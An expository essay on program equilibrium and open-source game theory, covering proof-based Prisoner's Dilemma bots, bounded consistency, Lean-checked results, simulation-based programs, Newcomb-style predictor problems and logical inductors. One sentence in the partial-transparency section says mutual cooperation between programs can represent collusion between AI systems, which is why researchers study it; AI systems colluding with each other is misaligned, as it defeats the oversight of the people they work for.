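It's not known how much more than *k* such proofs need in general, a question closely tied to consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any particular *n*, but not for all *n* at once. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether about *n* symbols are enough. They call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer.

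The outcomes of some simple-looking games depend on this problem. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. A human reader can see immediately that it cooperates with DupocBot, because the texts differ and the search fails. But to cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof within *k* symbols that another search with budget *k* fails. If it finds one, the system can also prove Con(n) in about *n* symbols, for *n* slightly below *k*. So nobody currently knows whether DupocBot cooperates or defects and gets the 5 points.

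### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues considered it a serious weakness that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could safely get 5. They designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

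Barasz and colleagues showed that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and not how its opponent treats third parties, can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Suppose PrudentBot's opponent is FairBot, which has no limit on proof length. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for such a proof fails. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects. But to show that it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

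PrudentBot therefore checks the condition about DefectBot in a stronger system, PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It still uses Peano Arithmetic to prove that the opponent cooperates with it. With this combination, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, and no opponent can exploit it. If it used Peano Arithmetic for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with its copy. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires showing that a search in PA+1 fails. Barasz and colleagues do this in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

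Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. They were interested because it might drive CooperateBots out of a population of programs and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive. The difficulty is that although the proof system can prove that a particular search fails, the proof may be too long for a bounded program's budget.

Duclaux and colleagues answer that bounded PrudentBot exists. They define it with a single budget *k* for both conditions and work out its moves against fourteen programs, including itself. I think this answer is weaker than it appears, because the moves depend on whether the relevant proofs of failure fit within *k*. If they don't fit, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen, as DefectBot would. If they do, it cooperates with DupocBot, its own copy and two others. Their definition doesn't give the condition about DefectBot a larger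 budget, which would be the natural counterpart of PA+1.

### CDEBot

Critch and colleagues also considered a game with a third move, E for "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D | Opponent plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Player plays D | 3 | 1 | −1 |
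| Player plays E | 4 | 2 | 0 |

EupodBot ("Encroach Unless Proof Of Defection") plays D if it can prove that its opponent plays D, and otherwise plays E. A reasonable program would aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if it can't get that, and encroach only as a last resort. CDEBot searches for a proof of (C, C), then for a proof of (D, D), and plays E if it finds neither. Writing a bounded version of CDEBot that reaches (C, C) with DupocBot and (D, D) with EupodBot was left as an open problem.

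The match with EupodBot is more difficult. Löb's theorem applies only if the code implies that a proof of (D, D) would lead both programs to play D, but CDEBot plays D only after its search for (C, C) fails. EupodBot never plays C, so no proof of (C, C) exists if the system is sound. But to prove that the search fails, the system would again have to prove its own consistency up to the relevant length. Reversing the order of CDEBot's searches would only move the problem to its match with DupocBot.

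Critch and colleagues thought that PrudentBot and CDEBot might be easy with existing methods, or might require new theory. Duclaux and colleagues don't address CDEBot, and the problem still seems open.

### What computers have checked

Critch and colleagues introduced DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against *every* program once its budget is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so any proof that DIMCID defects can be extended to a proof of the statement DIMCID searches for. Finding that proof makes it defect, which is the self-fulfilling pattern Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had posed DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and wrongly answered that both cooperate. The correction also settles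 another of the 2022 open problems, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet.

Two projects in 2026 used Lean 4, a proof assistant, to check results about proof-based programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs. It gives handwritten proofs, checked by Lean, for all 45 pairings, including each program against its own copy. It also presents an automated pipeline that turns a strategy described in ordinary language into theorems that Lean accepts. Without help, the pipeline found proofs for 40 of the 45 results.

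Duclaux and colleagues cover twelve programs, which make 78 pairings. Lean has checked an unconditional result for 69 of them, including DupocBot against CupodBot. For each of the other nine, Lean has checked a conditional theorem that gives one outcome if a particular proof fits within the budget and another if it doesn't. If the proof fits, the bounded consistency problem has a positive answer. All nine involve either DupocBot or CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

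Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code, in about two months. Lean checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so this doesn't weaken the results. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should, and trust the existing logic library that the code builds on. About 96,000 of the lines prove one fact, the polynomial limit on how long the system takes to verify its own proofs. Nobody ran the proof searches, which would be impractical. The theorems establish what the programs would do, in many cases only for budgets above an unknown threshold.

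It's unclear whether the two papers are stages of the same project. Both use Lean 4 and list the equilibria of the "program meta-game" of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But each claims to be the first formalisation of its kind, and Duclaux and colleagues don't cite the workshop paper.

### Partial knowledge of the other program

So far, each program has had the other's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. They are interested in this partly because mutual cooperation can represent collusion between AI systems.

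They first prove that some information about an opponent's program doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent can't respond to the switch, so the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness if its author can change what it does on every other input.

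Their experiments use eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate the opponent against simple test programs. TitForTatBot, for example, copies the move the opponent would make against CooperateBot. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

To construct a belief, the experimenters give each of the eight programs a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the opponent's true program. They measure distance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight opponents the two programs treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

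Transparency is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average. Each program cooperates if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with is at least a threshold called caution.

Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria for each combination of caution and transparency, in steps of 0.01. They also simulated populations that start as random mixtures of programs, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. This table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

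| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population settled on it above the threshold. Below the threshold, nearly all did. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled among several programs and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

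These figures assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget, which affects two of the pairings, both involving DupocBot. If those proofs do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. Even at full transparency, 41 of 1,000 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended, whereas all 1,000 had reached full cooperation under the original assumption.

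The choice of programs also affects how often populations reach full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency simulation after adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program, DupocTrollBot, which defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. DefectBot gets 3 points from each meeting with DupocTrollBot, and DupocBot gets none. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%.

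## An opponent with more computing power than the predictor

Suppose a predictor has time for a billion steps of computation, and its opponent's program takes a trillion. The program may be only a page long and easy to read, but the predictor can't run it to the end. Whether the predictor can still forecast the opponent's move depends on how those trillion steps affect the move.

### The cost of simulation

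Simulating a slow opponent is itself slow, and two programs that simulate each other need some way to stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the one described earlier, cooperating outright with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.01, the program looks like this:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opp_source):
    if random() < 0.01: return C
    return run(opp_source, GroundedFairBot.source)
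```

When two copies meet, the chain of simulations contains 100 programs on average, including the one actually playing. Half of all chains contain 69 programs or fewer, but about one in a hundred contains more than 458. The program at the end of the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate and each gets 3.

Against DefectBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates 1% of the time. It therefore averages 0.99 points instead of the 1 point it would get by always defecting, while DefectBot averages 1.04. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1.04 + 2.95p − 0.99p² points, which peaks at 3 when p = 1. So two copies of GroundedFairBot are in program equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, this holds for any ε up to one third. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower, since reducing ε to 0.1% lengthens the average chain to 1,000 programs.

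Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. He gives a general method for turning repeated-game strategies into programs, as long as the strategies react only to the opponent's last move. Each program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it comes from.

GroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that it's not obvious how bad this is, because the opponent's author might have picked CooperateBot at random from a series of programs. Each program after CooperateBot in the series would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with the one before it, so a program that exploits CooperateBot would lose the cooperation of the next one.

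The ε fix makes the chain finite, but it doesn't make the opponent faster. Suppose the opponent is a GroundedFairBot that does a trillion steps of unrelated work every time it runs. A chain of 100 programs contains about 50 copies of it, so simulating the chain takes about 50 trillion steps.

Filan objected that the program seems wasteful even without such extra work, because the two copies simulate each other for longer when ε is smaller, whereas proof-based programs only need to find one proof. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler (the software that translates source code into machine instructions) could analyse both programs before running them. It could determine that the chain ends with C and that all the other programs pass C along unchanged, then return C without running any simulations.

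The difference between proof and simulation is especially large when a program of each kind plays the other. CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It can easily find one against GroundedFairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move. Both programs therefore cooperate, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. But GroundedFairBot usually has to run CIMCIC's whole proof search to predict that CIMCIC will cooperate, which could take far longer than reading the proof.

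### Simulating several opponents

With two or more opponents, the ε fix no longer keeps the number of simulations under control. According to *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, a program that simulates n opponents makes n(1 − ε) further calls on average. For two opponents and ε = 0.01, that is 1.98 calls, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each level and reaches about 900 at the tenth.

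In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ensure that the simulations end by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one smaller than ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including itself, with some of the numbers removed from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs find a lower count, so the count falls at every level of simulation until a program acts without simulating.

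Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these programs halt against each other with probability 1. However, their average running time is infinite when ε is small. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and very long chains are not rare enough to offset this growth. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store each result and reuse it, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. With three players and ε = 0.01, they run about 300 different simulations on average.

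These programs can sustain the same payoffs as Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs, as long as each player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum, but only with shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but any two pirates can hire lawyers and force a split that gives everyone 9.

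Suppose the first pirate defects with a probability of three quarters, using a random number that stays the same in all the simulations another pirate runs. Each of the other two then sees a defection three quarters of the time, but independently of each other and of what the first pirate actually does, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The first pirate averages at least 10.65 gold pieces whatever punishment the other two choose, so cooperation among the three is not an equilibrium. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs, even ones more general than theirs, can sustain everything that text comparison can.

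### A short proof about a long computation

This program takes a trillion passes through a loop before it cooperates:

```
def Q(opp_source):
    x = 0
    for i in range(10**12):
        x = (x*x + i) % 1000003
    return C
```

At a hundred million passes per second, it would run for nearly three hours. But a predictor can prove almost immediately that it returns C:

1. The loop counter increases by one on each pass, and the loop stops after a trillion passes. (Meaning of "for")
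2. Each pass only changes the value of x. It can't return a move, stop the program or cause an error. (Inspection of the fourth line)
3. So the program reaches its last line. (From 1 and 2)
4. The last line returns C whatever the value of x. (Meaning of "return")
5. So Q returns C. (From 3 and 4)

The proof contains the number one trillion but doesn't have a separate step for each pass of the loop. If the loop ran for 10^100 passes instead, the proof would need fewer than a hundred extra digits each time the number appeared. In general, a proof of this kind for a loop of N passes is about log N long.

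A proof that sets out a whole computation can be far longer than the computation itself. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an online post about proof-based agents, points out that writing down a machine's memory after t steps can take about t symbols. A proof that does this at every step of an N-step computation can therefore need about N²/2 symbols, which is 5 × 10^23 for a trillion steps.

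Not every long loop has a shortcut. If Q returned C only when the final x was even, the predictor would have to find out what x is, with no obvious way to do so except running the loop. But if the loop only added up the values of i, the formula for the sum of consecutive numbers would show that the total is even, so the predictor could again prove that Q cooperates. Without a proof, a predictor can still assign a probability to the answer, as logical inductors do.

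### An opponent that does the opposite

The predictor can't always find a shortcut, however clever its method. The opponent's author can write a program that runs the predictor and then contradicts it:

```
def DiagonalBot(predictor_source):
    forecast = run(predictor_source, DiagonalBot.source)
    if forecast == C: return D
    return C
```

A diagonal opponent simulates the predictor's analysis of the opponent's source code, then does the opposite of what the predictor answers. Suppose the predictor always answers within T steps. If the opponent needs c steps to simulate each of the predictor's steps, and d steps to prepare its own source code and reverse the answer, it finishes within cT + d steps. If T is a billion, c is 10 and d is 1,000, that limit is just over ten billion steps. If the opponent can run the predictor's code directly instead of simulating it step by step, c is close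 to 1, so the opponent needs only slightly more time than the predictor.

Any definite forecast is wrong, as in Turing's proof about the halting problem. This holds whether the predictor uses proofs, simulation or statistics, because the opponent runs the same method. The predictor can't just run the opponent, because that would take more than T steps. Computer scientists use the same argument to show that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that programs with less time can't.

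But a diagonal opponent is unpredictable only to the predictor it was built for and to others that are no faster. A predictor that can run for a little over a hundred billion steps could simulate the opponent in this example, again using ten steps to simulate each of the opponent's. An opponent that contradicts this faster predictor would need about a trillion steps.

A predictor that forecasts a move only after finding a proof in a sound system outputs "not settled" here, and DiagonalBot plays C. The predictor therefore makes no wrong forecast.

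Being unpredictable doesn't necessarily help an opponent. Suppose the opponent runs DupocBot and plays the opposite of its move. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot defects and the opponent cooperates, so the opponent gets 0 while DupocBot gets 5.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box ("one-box") or take both it and a transparent box ("two-box"). The transparent box contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty.

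| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, not a detailed simulation, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely. *Example decision theory problem*, a 2011 forum post, presented this as a case in which more computing power leads to a worse result. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

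The agent starts by computing what the predictor will do. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it's empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor knows that the agent reasons this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the forecast might have one-boxed and received $1,000,000.

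*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares a formal model of this problem, which it credits to Slepnev, with a case in which the agent does well. One player searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic, an idealisation because the search has no limit. The other searches only proofs up to length N, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

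| Case | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trusts Predictor | All proofs in Peano Arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in Peano Arithmetic | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none.

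In Agent Trusts Predictor, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right. If there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the agent one-boxes, then the agent does one-box, because Peano Arithmetic is sound. If the agent one-boxes, there is a proof of this in Peano Arithmetic, which consists of writing out the agent's finite computation. Both facts have short proofs in ZFC, of length about log N, so the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

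In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can prove what the predictor will do. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 and does so. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and still two-boxes. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it, predicts two-boxing, and leaves the box empty.

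A short proof that covers both possible contents of the box therefore lets the predictor correctly forecast an agent that searches without limit. The agent's extra computing power hurts it because, once it has computed the forecast, it treats the contents of the box as fixed. It never finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, although an agent would get that amount if the predictor could prove that it would one-box.

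A commenter on the post partly defended the agent's choice. The agent's proof system can't establish that the predictor's system is consistent, so two-boxing is arguably correct given what the agent knows. But the commenter found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would lead to $0 without also proving that it would lead to $1,000,000. Both statements are true in the logician's sense of "if", because the agent doesn't one-box.

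### Can a weaker predictor be reliable?

Several commenters on *Example decision theory problem* doubted that the problem makes sense. One argued that it contradicts itself by assuming both that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and that the predictor acts the same whatever the agent chooses. Another said that the problem doesn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof, and thought the predictor would find none when the agent simulates it. The formal model resolves both objections, because the box stays empty if the predictor finds no proof, and the predictor does find one.

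The complaint that the predictor has an unfair advantage is harder to dismiss, because the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is slower than the agent but has stronger axioms. These axioms let it trust the agent's reasoning, while the agent can't prove that the predictor is sound. If each player's system could prove that the other's was consistent, both systems would be inconsistent. So the model shows that a predictor can make up for a lack of time with stronger axioms, but not that a predictor with less time and weaker axioms could forecast this agent.

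habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, makes a more general claim, that if one agent can predict another, the second can't also predict the first. The argument is that the stronger agent could simulate the weaker one, see which of its own actions the weaker one expects, and then choose something else. If both could predict perfectly, there would be an infinite regress. This is right about an opponent that sets out to contradict the predictor, and habryka's subject is conflict with a more capable adversary. As a claim about agents in general it is too strong. Two DupocBots with large enough budgets prove what each other will do, and there is no regress because neither acts contrary to the other's forecast.

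The main question is therefore whether a faster opponent would have a reason to contradict the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, contradicting a naive predictor could bring $1,001,000. But if the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent one-boxes, and its proof system is sound, no agent can get more than $1,000,000. An agent can get that much only if the predictor can prove it will one-box, which gives the agent a reason to be predictable. A fast agent could do this by settling its choice early in its program, before it computes the forecast. Like Q, it could then spend a trillion steps on something else and still be easy to predict.

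An agent that already uses the decision procedure in the formal model can't easily limit which proofs it relies on. One commenter asked what would happen if the agent found a proof that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. To benefit from this discovery, the agent would have to stop searching or ignore a longer proof it had found, and the procedure has no step for either.

### Editing the opponent's code

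A predictor could also try to remove the part of its opponent's program that takes the most computation before analysing the rest. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to do this and explains why it didn't work. The aim was to avoid both nested simulations and difficult proofs by checking whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit a program it believes will cooperate.

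The author first considered running the opponent against CooperateBot. GroundedFairBot passes this test quickly, but an opponent can detect that it is playing CooperateBot and not the predictor, then cooperate in the test and defect in the real game. The same strategy defeats any test that uses a program that ignores its opponent's code.

The more serious attempt, NiceProbeInspector, edits the opponent's source code, replacing any simulation of NiceProbeInspector with the answer C. It then analyses the edited program and cooperates if that program can no longer return D. For GroundedFairBot, the analysis is trivial because the edited program either cooperates outright or returns the substituted C. If the method worked, a slow predictor could predict the actions of an opponent that spends nearly all its time on simulations.

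NiceProbeInspector substitutes C only for simulations of its own play against the opponent. If it replaced every simulation with C, it would misjudge an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. That opponent would appear to cooperate but would really defect. Replacing only some simulations requires rules that stop opponents from disguising the ones that should be replaced, for instance by copying the predictor's program to a variable with a different name.

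Even with such rules, NiceProbeInspector and its own copy defect against each other. There are no simulations to replace, because the copy also works by editing and analysing code, and the analysis can't determine what the copy will do. Replacing the copy's analysis with C as well would mean accepting opponents that rewrite NiceProbeInspector to always defect and then analyse the result.

The other problem arises with BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies its move, but defects if the simulation hasn't finished. The edit removes the simulation, so BudgetBot appears certain to cooperate, and NiceProbeInspector cooperates. In the real game, if NiceProbeInspector's analysis takes more than a second, BudgetBot runs out of time and defects, so NiceProbeInspector gets 0. The edited program shows what BudgetBot would do if it finished simulating its opponent, but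 not whether it will finish. GroundedFairBot can also make BudgetBot run out of time, but it simulates the real BudgetBot, so it usually detects the defection and copies it.

One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, part of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. That would limit the total computation and make each program's time limit explicit. But like BudgetBot, a program whose share is too small would still have to choose a move without knowing what its opponent will do.

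## A family of programs forecast before any proof is found

An agent that decides by proof learns nothing useful from its opponent's source code until it finds a proof. In an early online discussion of such agents, one participant argued that two of them could not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless they used very similar theorem provers.

This objection concerns a more general kind of agent than FairBot, one that tries to prove statements such as "if I cooperate, I will get at least 3 points" about each of its moves, then makes the move with the best guarantee. If two such agents meet and the second searches longer proofs than the first, the first can show that cooperating is worth 3 points only by showing that the second won't find a proof that defecting is better. That is again a claim that a search will fail, and it depends on the consistency of the other agent's axioms. The objection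 doesn't apply to FairBots, which can cooperate even when their proof systems differ.

Another participant replied that such agents can go wrong even if their axioms are consistent. If an agent is going to defect, then "if I cooperate, I will get 0" is true in the logician's sense of "if", and an agent that happens to prove this early may defect because of it. This participant still expected sensibly built agents to cooperate if they had enough time, but had no proof. The objector suggested that the agents treat consistency as probable instead of trying to prove it. An agent that does so is betting on the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate".

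### When the bet pays

Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the predictor cooperates, and r the probability that the opponent cooperates if the predictor defects. With the payoffs used here, cooperating brings 3 points with probability q and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3q. Defecting brings 5 points with probability r and otherwise 1, for an average of 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r. So cooperating is better when 3q > 1 + 4r.

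| r | Average from defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | q is above 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | q is above 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 3 | never (q = 1 only gives a tie) |

If the opponent's move is unrelated to the predictor's, q and r are equal and defecting is always better. Cooperating is better only if q exceeds r by more than (1 + r)/3, which is at least a third. A forecast that the opponent is 90% likely to cooperate therefore isn't enough to justify cooperating. If q is 0.9, cooperating averages 2.7 points, which beats defecting only if r is below 0.425.

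### Why ordinary probability theory can't express the doubt

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that resolving uncertainty about an unseen coin toss requires observing the world, but thinking alone can resolve logical uncertainty, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even.

Probability theory doesn't allow logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose it follows from the axioms of arithmetic that the opponent's program returns C. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the program returns C, because every statement implies whatever follows from the axioms. So anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure that the program returns C as that 1 + 1 = 2, and can't give it a probability of 90%. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

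The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can construct such a set just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Nobody could avoid all such bets without knowing every logical consequence of what they already know. Garrabrant and colleagues require only protection from bookmakers who can find their bets *efficiently*.

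A participant in the online discussion gave a pseudorandom number generator as a clear case where a settled fact can have a meaningful probability. If no feasible calculation can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, then 50% is the right probability that the next bit is 1. Someone with unlimited computing power could deduce the generator's starting value from earlier bits and predict the next one, but a forecaster with realistic computing power could not.

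### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor sets a price for every statement in a formal language and updates the prices daily. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%.

A slow deductive process outputs theorems in the background. In the standard example, by day *n* it has output every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

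The traders are algorithms. Each day, a trader receives the history of prices and decides how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. There are two restrictions on efficient traders:

- The time a trader takes to produce its strategy for day *n* can grow no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as n² or n⁵.
- Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader can buy less and less as a price rises towards 50 cents, then start selling, but it can't jump from buying ten shares to selling ten at exactly 50 cents.

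A trader's success depends on the value of its cash and shares in every "world" that is still possible. A world assigns true or false to every statement, and remains possible as long as it is consistent with the published theorems under propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds possible at the time, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

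Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process outputs the theorem, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent. From then on, it gains 50 cents a day with no further risk, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a share of "A plays C" costs 20 cents and a share of "A plays D" costs 30 cents, so ten of each cost $5 in total. Once the published theorems imply that A plays one or the other, the 20 shares are worth $10 in every possible world, even if working out A's move would take another million years.

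A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This is the logical induction criterion.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, by constructing one from three parts.

The first part, MarketMaker, takes a trader and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. For example, suppose a trader combines two strategies for the same statement. If the price is p dollars, the first strategy buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and the second buys 30 × (0.8 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 30 − 40p shares, which is zero at a price of 75 cents. At that price, the first sells 1.5 shares and the second buys 1.5.

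When there are many statements, changing one price may change the orders for all the others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but it applies only to continuous functions, so traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm then searches through rational numbers until it finds prices that are close enough.

The second part, Budgeter, alters a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget. The third, TradingFirm, combines budgeted versions of all the efficient traders into one giant trader, adding more of them each day so that every day's calculation is finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the giant trader. MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that the giant trader can't exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can either.

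This algorithm's prices come to reflect a pattern in programs because otherwise some trader could make money from it, even though no part of the algorithm is specifically designed to recognise such patterns.

### Forecasting A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on

Suppose the predictor faces a family of opponents, A₁, A₂, A₃, … Writing out the source code of Aₙ must take at most polynomial time in *n*, but running it can take any amount of time. On day *n*, the predictor has to forecast whether Aₙ will cooperate, though the deductive process may not publish the answer until much later. This table lists what happens to the price of "Aₙ plays C" on day *n* as *n* increases.

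| Family | Price approaches |
|---|---|
| Every Aₙ provably plays C | $1 |
| Every Aₙ provably plays D | $0 |
| Moves look random, with 90% cooperation | 90 cents |
| Aₙ plays C exactly when this price is below 50 cents | 50 cents |

The first two results follow from a theorem called provability induction. Suppose every Aₙ plays C, but the price on day *n* is below 90 cents for infinitely many *n*. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, hold it until the deductive process publishes Aₙ's move, and then repeat. It would gain more than 10 cents each time without risking more than its first 90 cents, so it would exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price can be below 90 cents on only finitely many days. The same holds for any other level below $1.

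The forecast can come long before the proof. If the deductive process takes 1 day to settle A₁, 10 days for A₂, 100 days for A₃, and so on, it takes 10¹⁹ days to settle A₂₀. The price of "Aₙ plays C" still gets close to $1 by day *n* once *n* is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, might reasonably trust the next one.

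This works even if there is no proof that every program in the family plays C. Each program that halts has a proof of its own move, but DupocBot would need to find a separate proof for each opponent, perhaps as long as the opponent's whole computation. A logical inductor's probability that Aₙ plays C still approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability for the general statement "every Aₙ plays C" does not approach 1, because in the limit a logical inductor never assigns probability 1 to a statement that its axioms can't prove.

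Provability induction also helps when proof searches fail, a problem for several proof-based programs. For example, DupocBot may be unable to prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot defects only against CupodBot. If a logical inductor faces versions of CupodTrollBot with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, its probability that the next one will cooperate approaches 1.

More generally, let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms are consistent, the probability on day *n* that no proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction approaches 1. The agent therefore comes to treat consistency as probable for proofs of any particular length without having to prove it, which is close to what the objector asked for.

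### Programs that may never halt

If a program that runs forever counts as playing a default move, the predictor also has to consider whether its opponent halts. The price of "Aₙ halts" on day *n* approaches $1 for a family of programs that all halt, and $0 for a family of programs that all provably run forever.

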